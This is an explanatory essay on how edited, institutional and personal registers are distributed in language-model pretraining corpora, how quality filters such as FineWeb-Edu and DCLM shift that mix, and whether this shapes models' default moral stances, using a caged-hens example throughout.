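# Edited and Institutional Text in Pretraining Corpora and the Moral Defaults of Language Models

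## What are edited and institutional registers?

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large collection of existing text. This collection, the pretraining corpus, includes encyclopedia articles, news reports, company websites and published books, as well as blogs, forum threads and product reviews. When people ask a model a moral question without requesting a particular viewpoint, it usually still takes a position, which is its default moral stance. One explanation for this stance is that most of the corpus comes from editors and organisations, and that models adopt the moral habits of such writing. Testing this explanation requires some terms from linguistics and machine learning, which an example can help introduce.

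Suppose the question is whether it is wrong to keep laying hens in cages. Here are four passages that bear on it, all invented for illustration. An encyclopedia entry:

> A battery cage is a wire enclosure for laying hens. Animal-welfare organisations oppose the system on the ground that hens in it cannot nest or spread their wings. Producers' associations reply that cages limit disease and keep eggs affordable. Several countries prohibit the system.

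A news report:

> Campaigners gathered outside the county offices on Tuesday as councillors approved a 200,000-hen cage unit. "It's cruelty with planning permission," said one protester. The farm's owner said the unit would meet every legal standard and create 14 jobs.

A company page:

> Caring for our hens comes first. Our modern colony housing exceeds all welfare regulations, and beak treatment takes place under veterinary supervision. Every year our farms bring 90 million affordable, nutritious eggs to family tables.

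A forum post:

> honestly yeah, it's wrong. I worked a summer in one of those sheds and I still won't buy the cheap ones. people say "they're just chickens" but they never had to hear them

Only the forum post judges cages in the writer's own voice. The encyclopedia entry attributes two opposed positions to the people who hold them, and limits the dispute to suffering on one side and disease and price on the other. It does not discuss whether people may use hens at all. In the news report, a protester uses the word "cruelty", and the reporter states only that the gathering and the vote took place.

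Unlike the other texts, the company page contains no disagreement. It uses "colony housing" where it might have used "cage", and "beak treatment takes place" leaves out both the cutting and who does it. Li, Dunn and Nini (2022), in *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages*, observe that nominalisations (nouns made from verbs, such as "treatment") help a writer remove agency from a text. They are discussing scientific and academic prose, but the device is plainly useful to an egg producer too.

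### Register

Linguists call varieties like these registers. Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style*, the standard textbook, defines a register as "a variety associated with a particular situation of use", where the situation includes the purposes of the communication. Describing a register means describing the situation, finding the words and structures that are common in it, and explaining why the situation favours them. Friends in conversation often say "I" and "you" and ask many questions, because they are talking to each other about their own lives. These features are rare in news reports, because a reporter addresses no one in particular and her feelings are normally irrelevant. Registers differ in how often a feature occurs, and hardly any register has a feature that is found in no other.

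Biber and Conrad use "genre" only for the conventions that structure a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Register Always Matters* that machine-learning researchers mostly say "genre" where linguists say "register". From here on, the two words mean the same thing.

Li and colleagues cite authorship research suggesting that two people writing in the same situation typically write more alike than one person does across two situations, such as a forum post and a company web page. This is a reason to sort a corpus by situation rather than by author. Their own study compared tweets with Wikipedia articles in 60 languages and found that the relation between the two registers was consistent across languages. The study counted frequent words and character sequences, so its finding applies to grammar and phrasing, and it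 did not test opinions. Still, the finding gives some reason to expect that the mix of situations in a corpus matters in addition to the mix of people.

Some registers are also much more uniform than others. Gracheva (2023), in a dissertation on linguistic variation, reports earlier work that found encyclopedia articles fairly similar in situation and purpose, but opinion blogs and discussion forums very diverse. Claims about what a model learns from forums are therefore less reliable than the same claims about encyclopedias.

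### Edited, institutional and formal text

People who call writing "official" or "polished" often conflate three properties: whether the writer is one person, several people or an institution; whether the text was revised and edited; and how formal the language is. Biber and Conrad's checklist for describing a situation, which Gracheva reproduces, lists the first under participants and the second under production. Formality is a property of the language itself.

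Edited text is text that someone other than the author has checked against a standard, before or after publication. The standard may be factual accuracy, house style or libel law. Wikipedia articles qualify because other contributors revise them after publication.

Institutional text is written on behalf of an organisation rather than a person, whether or not anyone edited it. *What do we know about the world?* (2013), a collection edited by Gabrijela Kišiček and Igor Žagar, sets out the sociologist Erving Goffman's division of the "speaker" into an animator, who physically produces the words; an author, who chooses them; and a principal, whose position the words establish. In these terms, text is institutional when its principal is an organisation. For example, a copywriter is the author of the egg producer's page, but the company is its principal.

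Personal text is text that a person publishes under their own name or a pseudonym without an editor, such as blogs, comments, and reviews. Readers can often reply with text of their own. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English online, treats Reddit as a register in which any user can switch between addressor and addressee. A moderator who deletes abusive posts is almost an editor, but the remaining posts keep their writers' original wording, so they count as personal here.

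| Text | Edited | Institutional | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wikipedia article | Yes, largely after publication | Doubtful | Yes |
| Company page | In-house, if at all | Yes | Usually |
| Restaurant chain's joke on social media | In-house, if at all | Yes | No |
| Novel | Yes | No | Varies |
| Retired judge's blog | No | No | Yes |
| Forum post | No | No | Rarely |

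Three rows need explanation. A company's lawyer may well review its web page before publication, but the company chooses the standards, and no outsider has to check the page. Wikipedia is hard to classify because it has no obvious principal. An indefinite set of contributors writes each article, and none of them presents it as a personal position. Novels are edited, but editing does not make them statements by an organisation.

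Existing tools for sorting web text do not separate edited or institutional text from the rest. The classifier that Myntti and colleagues used has nine main labels, and it puts news and blogs together under "Narrative", although most news has passed an editor and most blogs have not. Counting registers therefore does not show how much of the text was edited.

### Four layers of value content

Value content is what a text asserts, reports, presupposes or leaves out about what is good, bad, permitted or required. Moral assertions, such as "it's wrong", are the easiest kind to spot. Someone searching a corpus for moral language will find these assertions and may assume they are all the value content it contains.

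In reported moral opinion, such as the protester's "cruelty" or the producers' "affordable", the writer passes on a judgement and leaves responsibility for it with somebody else. The writer is never entirely separate from the judgement, though. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman, Ann, repeats something her husband Don said. The words are Don's, but in repeating them Ann also takes her own stance towards what he did. Reporters can take a stance less openly through whom they quote, in what order, and whether they write "said" or "claimed".

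A presupposed norm is one that a sentence relies on to make sense but doesn't state. "Affordable, nutritious eggs" works as praise only if cheap eggs are a good thing. "Exceeds all welfare regulations" answers a moral worry only if the regulations are the right standard. In *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (2015), the philosopher Rae Langton explains how such norms can take hold, building on David Lewis's idea that a conversation has a kind of score that adjusts to what people say. If a remark requires an assumption to be acceptable or true, the other participants often grant it by default. Authority is one condition that lets a speaker create a norm this way, and Langton's examples include both a doctor and a quack doctor. Institutional text usually comes with some claim to authority, so on Langton's account it is well placed to establish norms without arguing for them. However, she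 is writing about people talking to each other, and applying her account to a program that learns from text is an analogy.

Omission is the hardest layer to identify. Every text leaves out nearly everything, so a gap is meaningful only by comparison, usually with other texts on the same subject. The company page leaves out the noise of the sheds, which is a gap when compared with the forum post but not when compared with a page of egg recipes. Jaworska (2020), in *Corporate discourse*, finds that a positive self-image is the dominant theme in the public documents and websites of corporations in every sector. She advises analysts to examine what such texts leave out as closely as what they include.

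### How a model picks these up

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that did come next and $N$ is the number of tokens. $L$ is small when the model gave high probability to what writers in fact wrote. No term in the formula marks a token as sincere, quoted or true. A token inside a moral verdict counts exactly as much as a token inside a postal address.

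Training can pick up all four layers because they all help with prediction. A model has to reflect how forum users judge cages to continue "honestly yeah, it's" in a thread about them. It has to track who holds which view to continue "Animal-welfare organisations oppose the system on the ground that". Presupposed norms show in which words appear together. "Affordable" often appears among words of praise, so a model that predicts well will use it as praise. The model also learns what a register omits, because the probabilities at each position sum to one and the continuations its writers avoid get very little. It learns that "although the hens suffer" is rare on company pages, but it can learn from other text that the same thought is common on forums.

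Next-token training teaches a model to predict what text comes next. A model trained on a mixed corpus therefore learns many voices, but not necessarily a single averaged opinion. Its default stance depends on which of those voices a question without other context elicits.

Studies of style suggest that language models can write in different registers, but with a narrower range than humans. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found that ChatGPT adapts its style when the prompt asks for a Wikipedia entry, but varies less between registers than human writers do. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) scored texts on Biber's scale from "involved" (personal, interactive) to "informational". When asked for spoken conversation, every model tested produced text that was less involved than real conversation.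 A corpus full of reference prose could explain this result, but so could a later stage of training. The result also concerns style, not values.

In pretraining, by far the longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across the full corpus. Many developers then add mid-training, a short period of the same kind of training on a smaller, more selective mixture. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has had no training as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, the only version most users ever use. The developer trains it on example answers and then on preferences, which are judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better.

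Experiments have found effects at both ends of this sequence. Myntti and colleagues trained small models of 1.71 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), each on web text from one register, and gave them standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Register had a large and unexpected effect on the scores. The model trained on news was among the worst, while the one trained on opinionated text, such as reviews and opinion blogs, came fourth. The tests did not measure the models' stance on moral questions. For post-training, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compared 16 frontier models with human writing and examined how base models differ from those trained to follow instructions. A companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), reports that base models generally matched the style of human texts better than instruction-trained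 models did. Post-training evidently shifts a model's register, so it may shift the moral stance too.

### The claim under examination

The explanation sketched at the start now divides into three statements. In each, "edited and institutional text" means text with either property.

1. Edited and institutional text makes up most of the pretraining corpus, measured in tokens.
2. It supplies most of the value content in the corpus.
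3. It sets the default moral stance of the finished model.

A corpus could consist mainly of company pages and product descriptions while nearly all its explicit moral argument appeared in forum threads and personal blogs. Statement 1 would then be true, but whether statement 2 was true would depend on what one counted. The forums would have the higher count of moral assertions, but the company pages might well have the higher count if presupposed norms and omissions were included, because almost every paragraph on those pages contains some of both.

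The amount of edited text in a corpus does not by itself determine the model's default stance either. Encyclopedic text could be a small part of the corpus and still set the stance if developers repeat it often during training, or if plainly worded questions tend to elicit reference prose. Edited text could also make up most of the corpus by every measure and have little influence on the finished model, because post-training replaced the base model's stance.

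An assistant asked about caged hens may well give the arguments on both sides and say who makes each one, much like the encyclopedia entry above. The model could have learned this style from Wikipedia, or equally from raters in post-training whom the developer had told to prefer balanced answers. The answer alone doesn't show which, so a researcher has to change the corpus and see whether the stance changes, or compare a base model with the assistant made from it.

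## How much of a training corpus is edited or institutional?

Developers built early training corpora from named sources, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and a collection of books, and chose how much of each to include, so the share of edited or institutional text could be worked out from those proportions. Corpora have since grown to trillions of tokens, and most of the text now comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Organize the Web* that recent datasets of this size draw only on Common Crawl and include no summary of their contents.

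Early attempts to summarize training corpora counted websites. Jesse Dodge and colleagues documented C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl from 2019, in a 2021 paper that Myntti and colleagues cite as evidence that filtering pages by web address biases what remains. The Washington Post ranked the websites in C4 in 2023. Such a ranking can't show how much of the text was edited, because a newspaper's site carries readers' comments and subscription offers as well as reports, and a blogging platform hosts both diarists and companies. There are also too many sites to sort by hand. Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 sites with more than a thousand pages each, and 14.7 million smaller ones, in 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text.

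### Labelling pages by the billion

Sorting by page instead of by site takes billions of labels, which only software can supply. Usually, a large language model labels a sample of pages, and a much smaller classifier learns to copy those labels, then labels the rest.

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 formats, such as "News Article" and "Personal Blog". These formats are close to what linguists call registers. They used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a 405-billion-parameter model, to choose a format for each page, given the page's address and text, descriptions of the formats, and five worked examples. They randomised the order of the formats for each page because a model may be more likely to choose options in certain positions. They kept the probability the model assigned to each format, so the training labels reflected any ambiguity in a page. They then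 trained a 140-million-parameter classifier, first on a million labels from a smaller model and then on 80,000 from the large one.

The accuracy figures compare the classifier with the large model, not with human readers. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifier chose the same format 91.8% of the time overall, and 80.5% of the time for the format with the lowest agreement. This threshold excludes 21% of the pages, presumably the hard ones. The large model also changes about 3% of its confident answers when the formats and examples appear in another order.

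The method scales to very large corpora. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) describes using a half-billion-parameter classifier to label 23.6 billion pages, or 24 trillion tokens, in about a week on 512 processors. One of the label sets is WebOrganizer's list of formats, and a page can have a second label where two fit.

WebOrganizer has no format for edited text, and the model has to infer from a page's address and text how the page was produced. A "Knowledge Article", for example, has an objective and neutral style and appears on a moderated platform such as Wikipedia or with a reputable source. An amateur historian's unedited page could get this label if it is written in that style. An organisation's "about" page can look similar, though the instructions to the model note that such pages are unverified and may be self-promotion. Comment sections and discussion forums share one format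 because models were uncertain between the two. Because each page gets only its most prominent format, a news report with readers' comments beneath it counts entirely as news or entirely as comments.

### The shares in one cleaned crawl

Wettig and colleagues ran the classifier over their 200 billion tokens and found that personal blogs were the largest format, with 22.9% of tokens, twice the share of product pages, the second largest. The table below groups the formats into edited, institutional and personal text, which Wettig and colleagues do not do. Each format is in only one group, so news counts as edited although it is also institutional.

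| Group | Formats, with their share of tokens (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | News articles 9.0; nonfiction writing 6.6; knowledge articles 3.6; academic writing 2.7 | 21.9 |
| Institutional | Product pages 11.5; organisational news 3.4; organisational "about" pages 1.7 | 16.6 |
| Personal | Personal blogs 22.9; comment sections 8.3; user reviews 1.9; personal "about" pages 1.1; question-and-answer forums 0.8 | 35.0 |
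| Unassigned | Content listings 7.9; tutorials 3.6; listicles 3.1; nine smaller formats | 26.6 |

Edited and institutional formats make up 38.5% of tokens, and personal formats make up 35.0%. On the most straightforward count, then, edited and institutional text is not a majority of this corpus. Its share reaches 52% only if the unassigned quarter of tokens is excluded. Even its 3.5-point lead over personal text is doubtful, because the classifier's labels differ from the large model's on about 8% of the pages that were easy for the large model. Errors in opposite directions may or may not cancel out.

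Which of the two groups is larger also depends on where "nonfiction writing" is assigned. WebOrganizer's definition covers long reads, profiles, editorials, essays, obituaries and memoirs by journalists and other professional writers. The label therefore includes both magazine features, most of which have had an editor, and professional writers' self-published essays, which have not. If the whole format moves to the personal group, edited and institutional text falls to 31.9% and personal text rises to 41.6%. If it is left unassigned, personal text is still the larger group, at 35.0% to 31.9%.

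Legal notices, customer support pages, technical documentation and lists of frequently asked questions are mostly written on behalf of organisations, so they could also be counted as institutional. Adding all four brings the edited and institutional total to 40.9%. Adding all content listings as well, which include sitemaps, product catalogues and search results, brings it to 48.8%. Passing half would require counting even more text as edited, such as every poem, song lyric and short story. Sitemaps and search results contain few sentences, so a majority that included them would be weak evidence about moral habits.

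These shares describe the web after basic cleaning but before quality filtering. Wettig and colleagues started with 1.6 trillion tokens, which simple cleaning rules and deduplication cut to 200 billion. Such rules use surface features like word length and repetition, so they may remove more of one register than another. Myntti and colleagues trained their models on a less thoroughly cleaned corpus for this reason. Many developers then apply a quality filter, which can change a format's share severalfold.

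### A second count with overlapping labels

Myntti and colleagues used HPLT v2, a corpus that combines pages from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The largest register in its English part is Informational Description (wikis and information sites), with about 695 billion tokens. Narrative (news and blogs) has 545 billion, Informational Persuasion (advertisements and commercial sites) has 421 billion, Opinion has 416 billion, and Interactive Discussion (forums) has 314 billion.

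These token counts can't be turned into percentages because a page gets every label that scores above a threshold, so some pages count two or three times and others not at all. About 70 billion tokens count both as instructions and as informational description. The narrower label "description of a thing or a person" has 781 billion tokens, more than the 695 billion of its whole register, even though it is only one part of that register. The counts are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

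HPLT v2's figures are rough, but they suggest a larger share of edited and institutional text than WebOrganizer's do. Informational description, persuasion and news come to 1,520 billion tokens, counting some pages more than once. Opinion, discussion and the part of Narrative that isn't news come to 871 billion. But Informational Description is a label for what a text does, not who wrote it, so it would cover a hobbyist's page about steam engines as well as a museum's. The two tools also differ on news. In HPLT v2, news accounts for 404 billion of Narrative's 545 billion tokens, while in WebOrganizer personal blogs outweigh news articles by two and a half to one. Definitions must explain part of this gap, since HPLT's scheme puts opinion blogs under Opinion and WebOrganizer puts long features under nonfiction writing, but it is unclear how much.

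HPLT has a label for machine translation, which WebOrganizer's list lacks. About 306 billion tokens carry this label, nearly as many as carry the label for forums. A machine-translated company page still has the company as its principal, but it may have gone online without anyone reading the English version.

A newer scheme has more labels but also doesn't separate edited from unedited text. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label 18 properties of a page, and used the largest, with 4 billion parameters, to annotate over three billion documents. One property, content type, has 18 values, and a page can have several. The value "opinion and editorial" includes both newspaper columns and personal essays with a clear stance, so it mixes edited and unedited opinion. Similarly, the value for reviews covers both film criticism and long app-store reviews.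 As with WebOrganizer, accuracy was measured by agreement with a larger model, here Gemini-3-Pro on 3,000 documents. Idahl and colleagues warn that their models and the reference model may share errors that only human readers would catch.

English figures may not apply to other languages. Idahl and colleagues used their annotations to compare six European languages in FineWeb-2, a web corpus whose makers processed every language the same way, and found that the languages still differed in their mix of content types. Commercial bias, a rating of how far a commercial interest affects a page's objectivity, was one of the properties that varied most. The researchers think these differences probably reflect what each language's web contains rather than the processing.

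### Text that crawls miss

Developers also add text from outside the web crawl. According to Wettig and colleagues, many add selected websites, such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, but these are small compared with Common Crawl. PDFs may matter more. Comparing German sources, Idahl and colleagues rated 21.4% of the documents in a PDF corpus as excellent in writing and presentation, against 2.4% in a web corpus. The rating doesn't measure editing, but people often publish reports, theses and official papers as PDFs, so adding many PDFs probably raises the edited and institutional share.

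Site owners can also withhold text by asking crawlers to stay out, through a small file called robots.txt, or by putting articles behind a paywall. Newspapers have a reason to do this because they sell what they write. The owners of large forums do too, since they can sell access to their users' posts, so blocking doesn't necessarily reduce the edited share. Wettig and colleagues cite *Consent in Crisis: The Rapid Decline of the AI Data Commons*, a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, for its analysis of licensing. Measuring how the restrictions have affected the mix would require register counts from before and after them, and no such comparison seems to exist.

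WebOrganizer assigns 0.9% of tokens to a format for pages that a paywall, a login or a technical fault has cut short. This share is a poor guide to how much text is missing, because it includes only the text that the crawl captured. A crawl may capture two sentences of a paywalled article and miss the other two thousand words.

Licensing, by contrast, can raise the share of edited text. A developer who pays a publisher for its archive can train on articles that no public crawl contains, and if many developers do so, their models are trained on more edited text than the open corpora suggest. This is very hard for outsiders to check. *Essential-Web v1.0* notes that even developers who release their models' weights rarely disclose what the training data contained, and that disclosure is becoming rarer. Wettig and colleagues mention an indirect method used by Jonathan Hayase and colleagues (2024),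 who inferred the data mixture of a private corpus from the rules a model's tokenizer uses to split text into tokens. But no one outside the companies can currently give the edited share for a closed model, and the shares above are at best a starting point for guessing it.

### From tokens to values

A register's share of the tokens can differ from its share of the value content. If register $r$ supplies a share $s_r$ of the tokens, and a fraction $m_r$ of its tokens carries value content, then its share of all the value content in the corpus is

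$$v_r = \frac{s_r\, m_r}{\sum_k s_k\, m_k}$$

WebOrganizer estimates $s_r$. There seems to be no estimate of $m_r$ for any pretraining corpus.

How much moral content comes from edited and institutional text depends heavily on what counts as moral content. The following example applies invented rates to the shares in the table. If open moral assertions make up 2% of edited and institutional text, 6% of personal text and 1% of the rest, edited and institutional text supplies about 25% of them and personal text 67%. If presupposed norms are also counted and the rates are 50%, 30% and 10%, since company pages are full of such norms, the edited and institutional share becomes 59%. Because edited and institutional text and personal text are close in size, personal text needs to be only a tenth denser in value content to contribute as much.

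The closest thing to a measurement comes from German text. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied moralizations, which are passages that use a moral value to support a demand or position. They made a dictionary of 3,000 words that can indicate morality, such as "freedom" and "guilt", and searched for short passages containing at least one of them in letters to the editor, interviews, parliamentary debates, opinion articles, court reports, Wikipedia discussion pages and nonfiction books.

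Most of these passages did not moralize. A sentence reporting that researchers collected data on child poverty, for example, contains a moral keyword but no demand. Moralizations made up 18% of passages in the training and development portions of the data and 45% in the test portion. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to closer review of the test portion, where three experts rechecked passages that earlier annotators had judged neutral. Counting keywords would therefore overstate how much moral assertion a corpus contains, while a single quick reading would understate it.

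The study finds that moralizing differs by genre. Demands were explicit in 66% of the cases from parliamentary debates, compared with 53% overall. Fairness and cheating came up especially often on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where contributors argue about how to improve an article and whether others are following the rules. So people who write neutral encyclopedia entries do moralize, but on pages that most readers never open. Newspapers edit opinion articles and letters to the editor before publishing them, which shows that editing alone doesn't remove moral argument from a text.

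But we can't get $m_r$ from the study, because Becker and colleagues collected similar numbers of passages from each genre and took only passages with a moral keyword. We can use their corpus to compare a moralizing court report with a moralizing letter, but not to estimate how often either occurs in ordinary text. The corpus also leaves out blogs and product pages, the two largest formats in WebOrganizer's count.

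Topic labels offer a rougher approach. WebOrganizer also sorts pages into 24 topics. The four likely to contain the most moral argument make up 20.6% of tokens: politics (7.9%, including social issues and activism), religion (4.8%), social life (4.8%) and crime and law (3.1%). Wettig and colleagues also measured how much can be inferred about a page's format from its topic, on a scale where 0 means nothing, and got about 0.10. The mix of formats on these topics may therefore not be far from the overall mix, with personal and edited text about as evenly matched as elsewhere. But an average this low can include strong pairings, such as the one between documentation and software development.

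Topic is also a poor proxy for moral engagement. Pages about caged hens would fall under several topics in the scheme. A page about a protest against a new hen unit belongs under politics, the egg producer's page belongs under food or industry (which includes agriculture), and the forum post from a former shed worker might go almost anywhere. A count of politics and religion pages would miss most of the text about hens in a corpus.

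*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) starts from a model's answers and looks for the training text behind them. It uses OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is open, and a search tool that links the model's outputs to training documents. For answers to moral questions in English, 96.4% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining, and most came from DCLM, a corpus made from Common Crawl. A corpus that large would produce many matches through size alone, so the result doesn't show that those documents caused the answers. The study sorts documents by corpus and training stage, not by register, but running WebOrganizer's public classifier on the retrieved documents would show how many are blogs, news reports or company pages.

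## How do filtering and weighting favour encyclopedic and educational text?

In cleaned but unfiltered English web text, edited and institutional formats together take up about as much space as personal ones. Developers rarely train on text in that state. Many first score every page with a classifier, called a quality filter, and discard those that score below a threshold. They may then train the model on chosen sources several times, or have another model rewrite pages in the style of an encyclopedia. All three steps can change the mix of registers without adding new human writing.

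### Early filters

For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to find web pages that resembled sources its developers assumed were good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. Their replica is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each word or short sequence of words a weight and adds up the weights. Its positive examples came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of e-books called Books3, and OpenWebText, a set of pages linked in popular Reddit posts. The largest sources in OpenWebText are mainstream news sites such as the BBC and the Guardian. The negative examples were random pages from Common Crawl.

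Gururangan and colleagues then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are broadly similar publications, and a school's postcode links it to census data. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, more urban and more educated areas, scored higher, but each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values was associated with a one-point rise on a 100-point scale, and articles from a wholly rural county scored about seven points below those from a wholly urban one. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

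The results for opinion pieces bear more directly on moral language. In a sample of 10,000, pieces with a first- or second-person pronoun scored about five points lower than comparable pieces without one. People who give a moral verdict in their own voice often say "I", as the former shed worker does in the forum post about caged hens, so the filter was slightly less likely to keep their writing. Topic had a much larger effect. A piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored an estimated 35 points higher than one about food.

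The filter measured resemblance to news, books and Wikipedia, as expected from its design, and its scores had little to do with other ideas of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored very high, while essays on whether to travel in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience, scored poorly. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning works, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

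### Two filters in current use

Later developers stopped treating particular publications as the standard for quality. Two of their filters, FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM filter, now appear in many open training recipes and define quality differently.

To build the FineWeb-Edu filter, its developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, rate more than 400,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, using a written list of criteria to award points. They then trained a much smaller model, with 110 million parameters, to predict these ratings with little enough computation to score a whole crawl. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describe the scale as measuring "adherence to academic topics and polished content". In their web data, the filter retained only 5.8% of documents at a threshold of 3 and 20.3% at a threshold of 2.

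The DCLM filter is a simpler classifier that works from single words and pairs of words. Its positive examples come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations, and OpenHermes 2.5, a set of example instructions and answers. According to Wettig and colleagues, most of these reference texts are conversations with GPT-4. The negative examples are random pages from the same crawl.

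None of the positive examples is an encyclopedia article. The Reddit answers are personal text, since nobody edits them, and the GPT-4 answers come from a model that had already been post-trained. A base model trained on DCLM has therefore learned from web pages that the filter chose partly because they resemble an assistant's answers. This complicates any comparison between base models and assistants, because the base model may already have some of the assistant's manner.

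### What each filter keeps

Wettig and colleagues scored the same 200 billion tokens of web text with both filters and kept the 30 billion that each scored highest. They call the shares of topics and formats in each selection that filter's "implicit" mixture, because nobody chose them directly. The table shows some of these shares and totals them in the same three groups as before.

| Share of tokens (%) | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
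|---|---|---|---|
| **Edited formats** | 21.9 | 45.3 | 26.7 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| **Institutional formats** | 16.6 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| **Personal formats** | 35.0 | 22.2 | 42.6 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |

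Edited and institutional formats together make up 38.5% of tokens before filtering, 53.4% after FineWeb-Edu filtering and 30.4% after DCLM filtering. Whether most of a corpus is edited or institutional can therefore depend on the filter, even when the crawl is the same.

Even in the FineWeb-Edu selection, whether edited and institutional text has a majority depends on how one classifies "nonfiction writing", which includes both magazine features and self-published essays by professional writers. Edited and institutional text drops to 39.7% of that selection, against 35.9% for personal text, if all nonfiction writing counts as personal. The same change would give personal text a majority of the DCLM selection, at 53.6%.

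Filtering also changes the mix of edited text. News articles lose share under both filters, while knowledge articles, academic writing and long nonfiction gain. Before filtering, news has two and a half times as many tokens as knowledge articles. After FineWeb-Edu filtering, knowledge articles have more than twice as many tokens as news. Company pages shrink even more than news, which removes many of the norms those pages presuppose. If a model picks up moral habits from the edited text in a filtered corpus, they come more from writing that explains a subject than from writing that reports events or sells products.

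Filtering also changes the mix of topics. Politics, religion, social life, and crime and law together make up 20.6% of the unfiltered tokens and 20.1% under FineWeb-Edu. Within that total, religion grows from 4.8% to 8.1%, while social life, which covers personal relationships, shrinks from 4.8% to 1.3%. So the FineWeb-Edu filter roughly preserves the overall share of moral subject matter but removes most of the text in which people discuss how to treat their friends and families. Under DCLM, the four topics rise to 25.8%, mainly because politics grows from 7.9% to 12.4%.

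These figures come from an experiment that kept the top 15% of one sample. The published FineWeb-Edu and DCLM datasets use their own thresholds, so their shares will differ. The format labels also contain errors, but those errors could not easily explain a fourfold rise in knowledge articles.

A filter changes more than the share of each format. Wettig and colleagues tested this by training models on randomly chosen pages, mixed in the same proportions of topics and formats as each filter's selection. For FineWeb-Edu, the proportions alone reproduced 84% of the filter's average benefit on standard tests. For DCLM they reproduced only 35%, so most of that filter's benefit comes from which pages it selects within each format. The blogs and comment threads that pass the DCLM filter are therefore probably atypical. Given the filter's positive examples, they probably contain a lot of patient explanation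 and perhaps fewer casual verdicts such as "honestly yeah, it's wrong". The 42.6% is therefore not the share of ordinary online talk.

### Does encyclopedic style alone raise a score?

An encyclopedia article could score well because of its content or its style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tried to separate the two. They instructed a large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, to rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping the original information and changing only the presentation. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu and two similar filters from Nvidia.

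| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

All three filters gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. In a further test of FineWeb-Edu alone, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area. The filters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three are built on the same small language model.

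The average rise is small on a scale of five, and most rewritten pages would still fall below the usual threshold of 3. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report that FineWeb-Edu would newly admit 6% of pages (about 7% in their abstract). Because the filter keeps so little of the web, a few per cent of all pages can make up a large part of what it keeps.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the fault lay in the small filter or in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the large model whose ratings it copies. Master's students rated 100 documents by the same written criteria, with three students per document. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points below the large model's, which suggests that the large model itself overrates such pages. But the researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be much smaller on ordinary pages.

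The experiment doesn't fully isolate encyclopedic style. A model that rewrites a messy page is also likely to drop stray menu items, correct the spelling and put the facts in order, and a fair reader might call the result more educational. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also note that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies. A comparison with another tidy style, such as a newspaper column's, would show how much of the rise is due to the encyclopedic style.

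A filter like this can change the moral text in a corpus even though none of its criteria mentions morality. If two pages make the same case against battery cages, one as a personal account and the other as an overview of the debate, the overview will tend to score higher. The filter can therefore increase the share of reported moral opinion and reduce the share of direct moral assertion.

### Why developers filter this way

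Developers mostly judge a filter by training a model on the text it keeps and giving the model standard tests. Common ones include MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu filtering raised a small model's average score on nine such tests from 51.6% to 54.2%, and DCLM filtering raised it to 55.1%.

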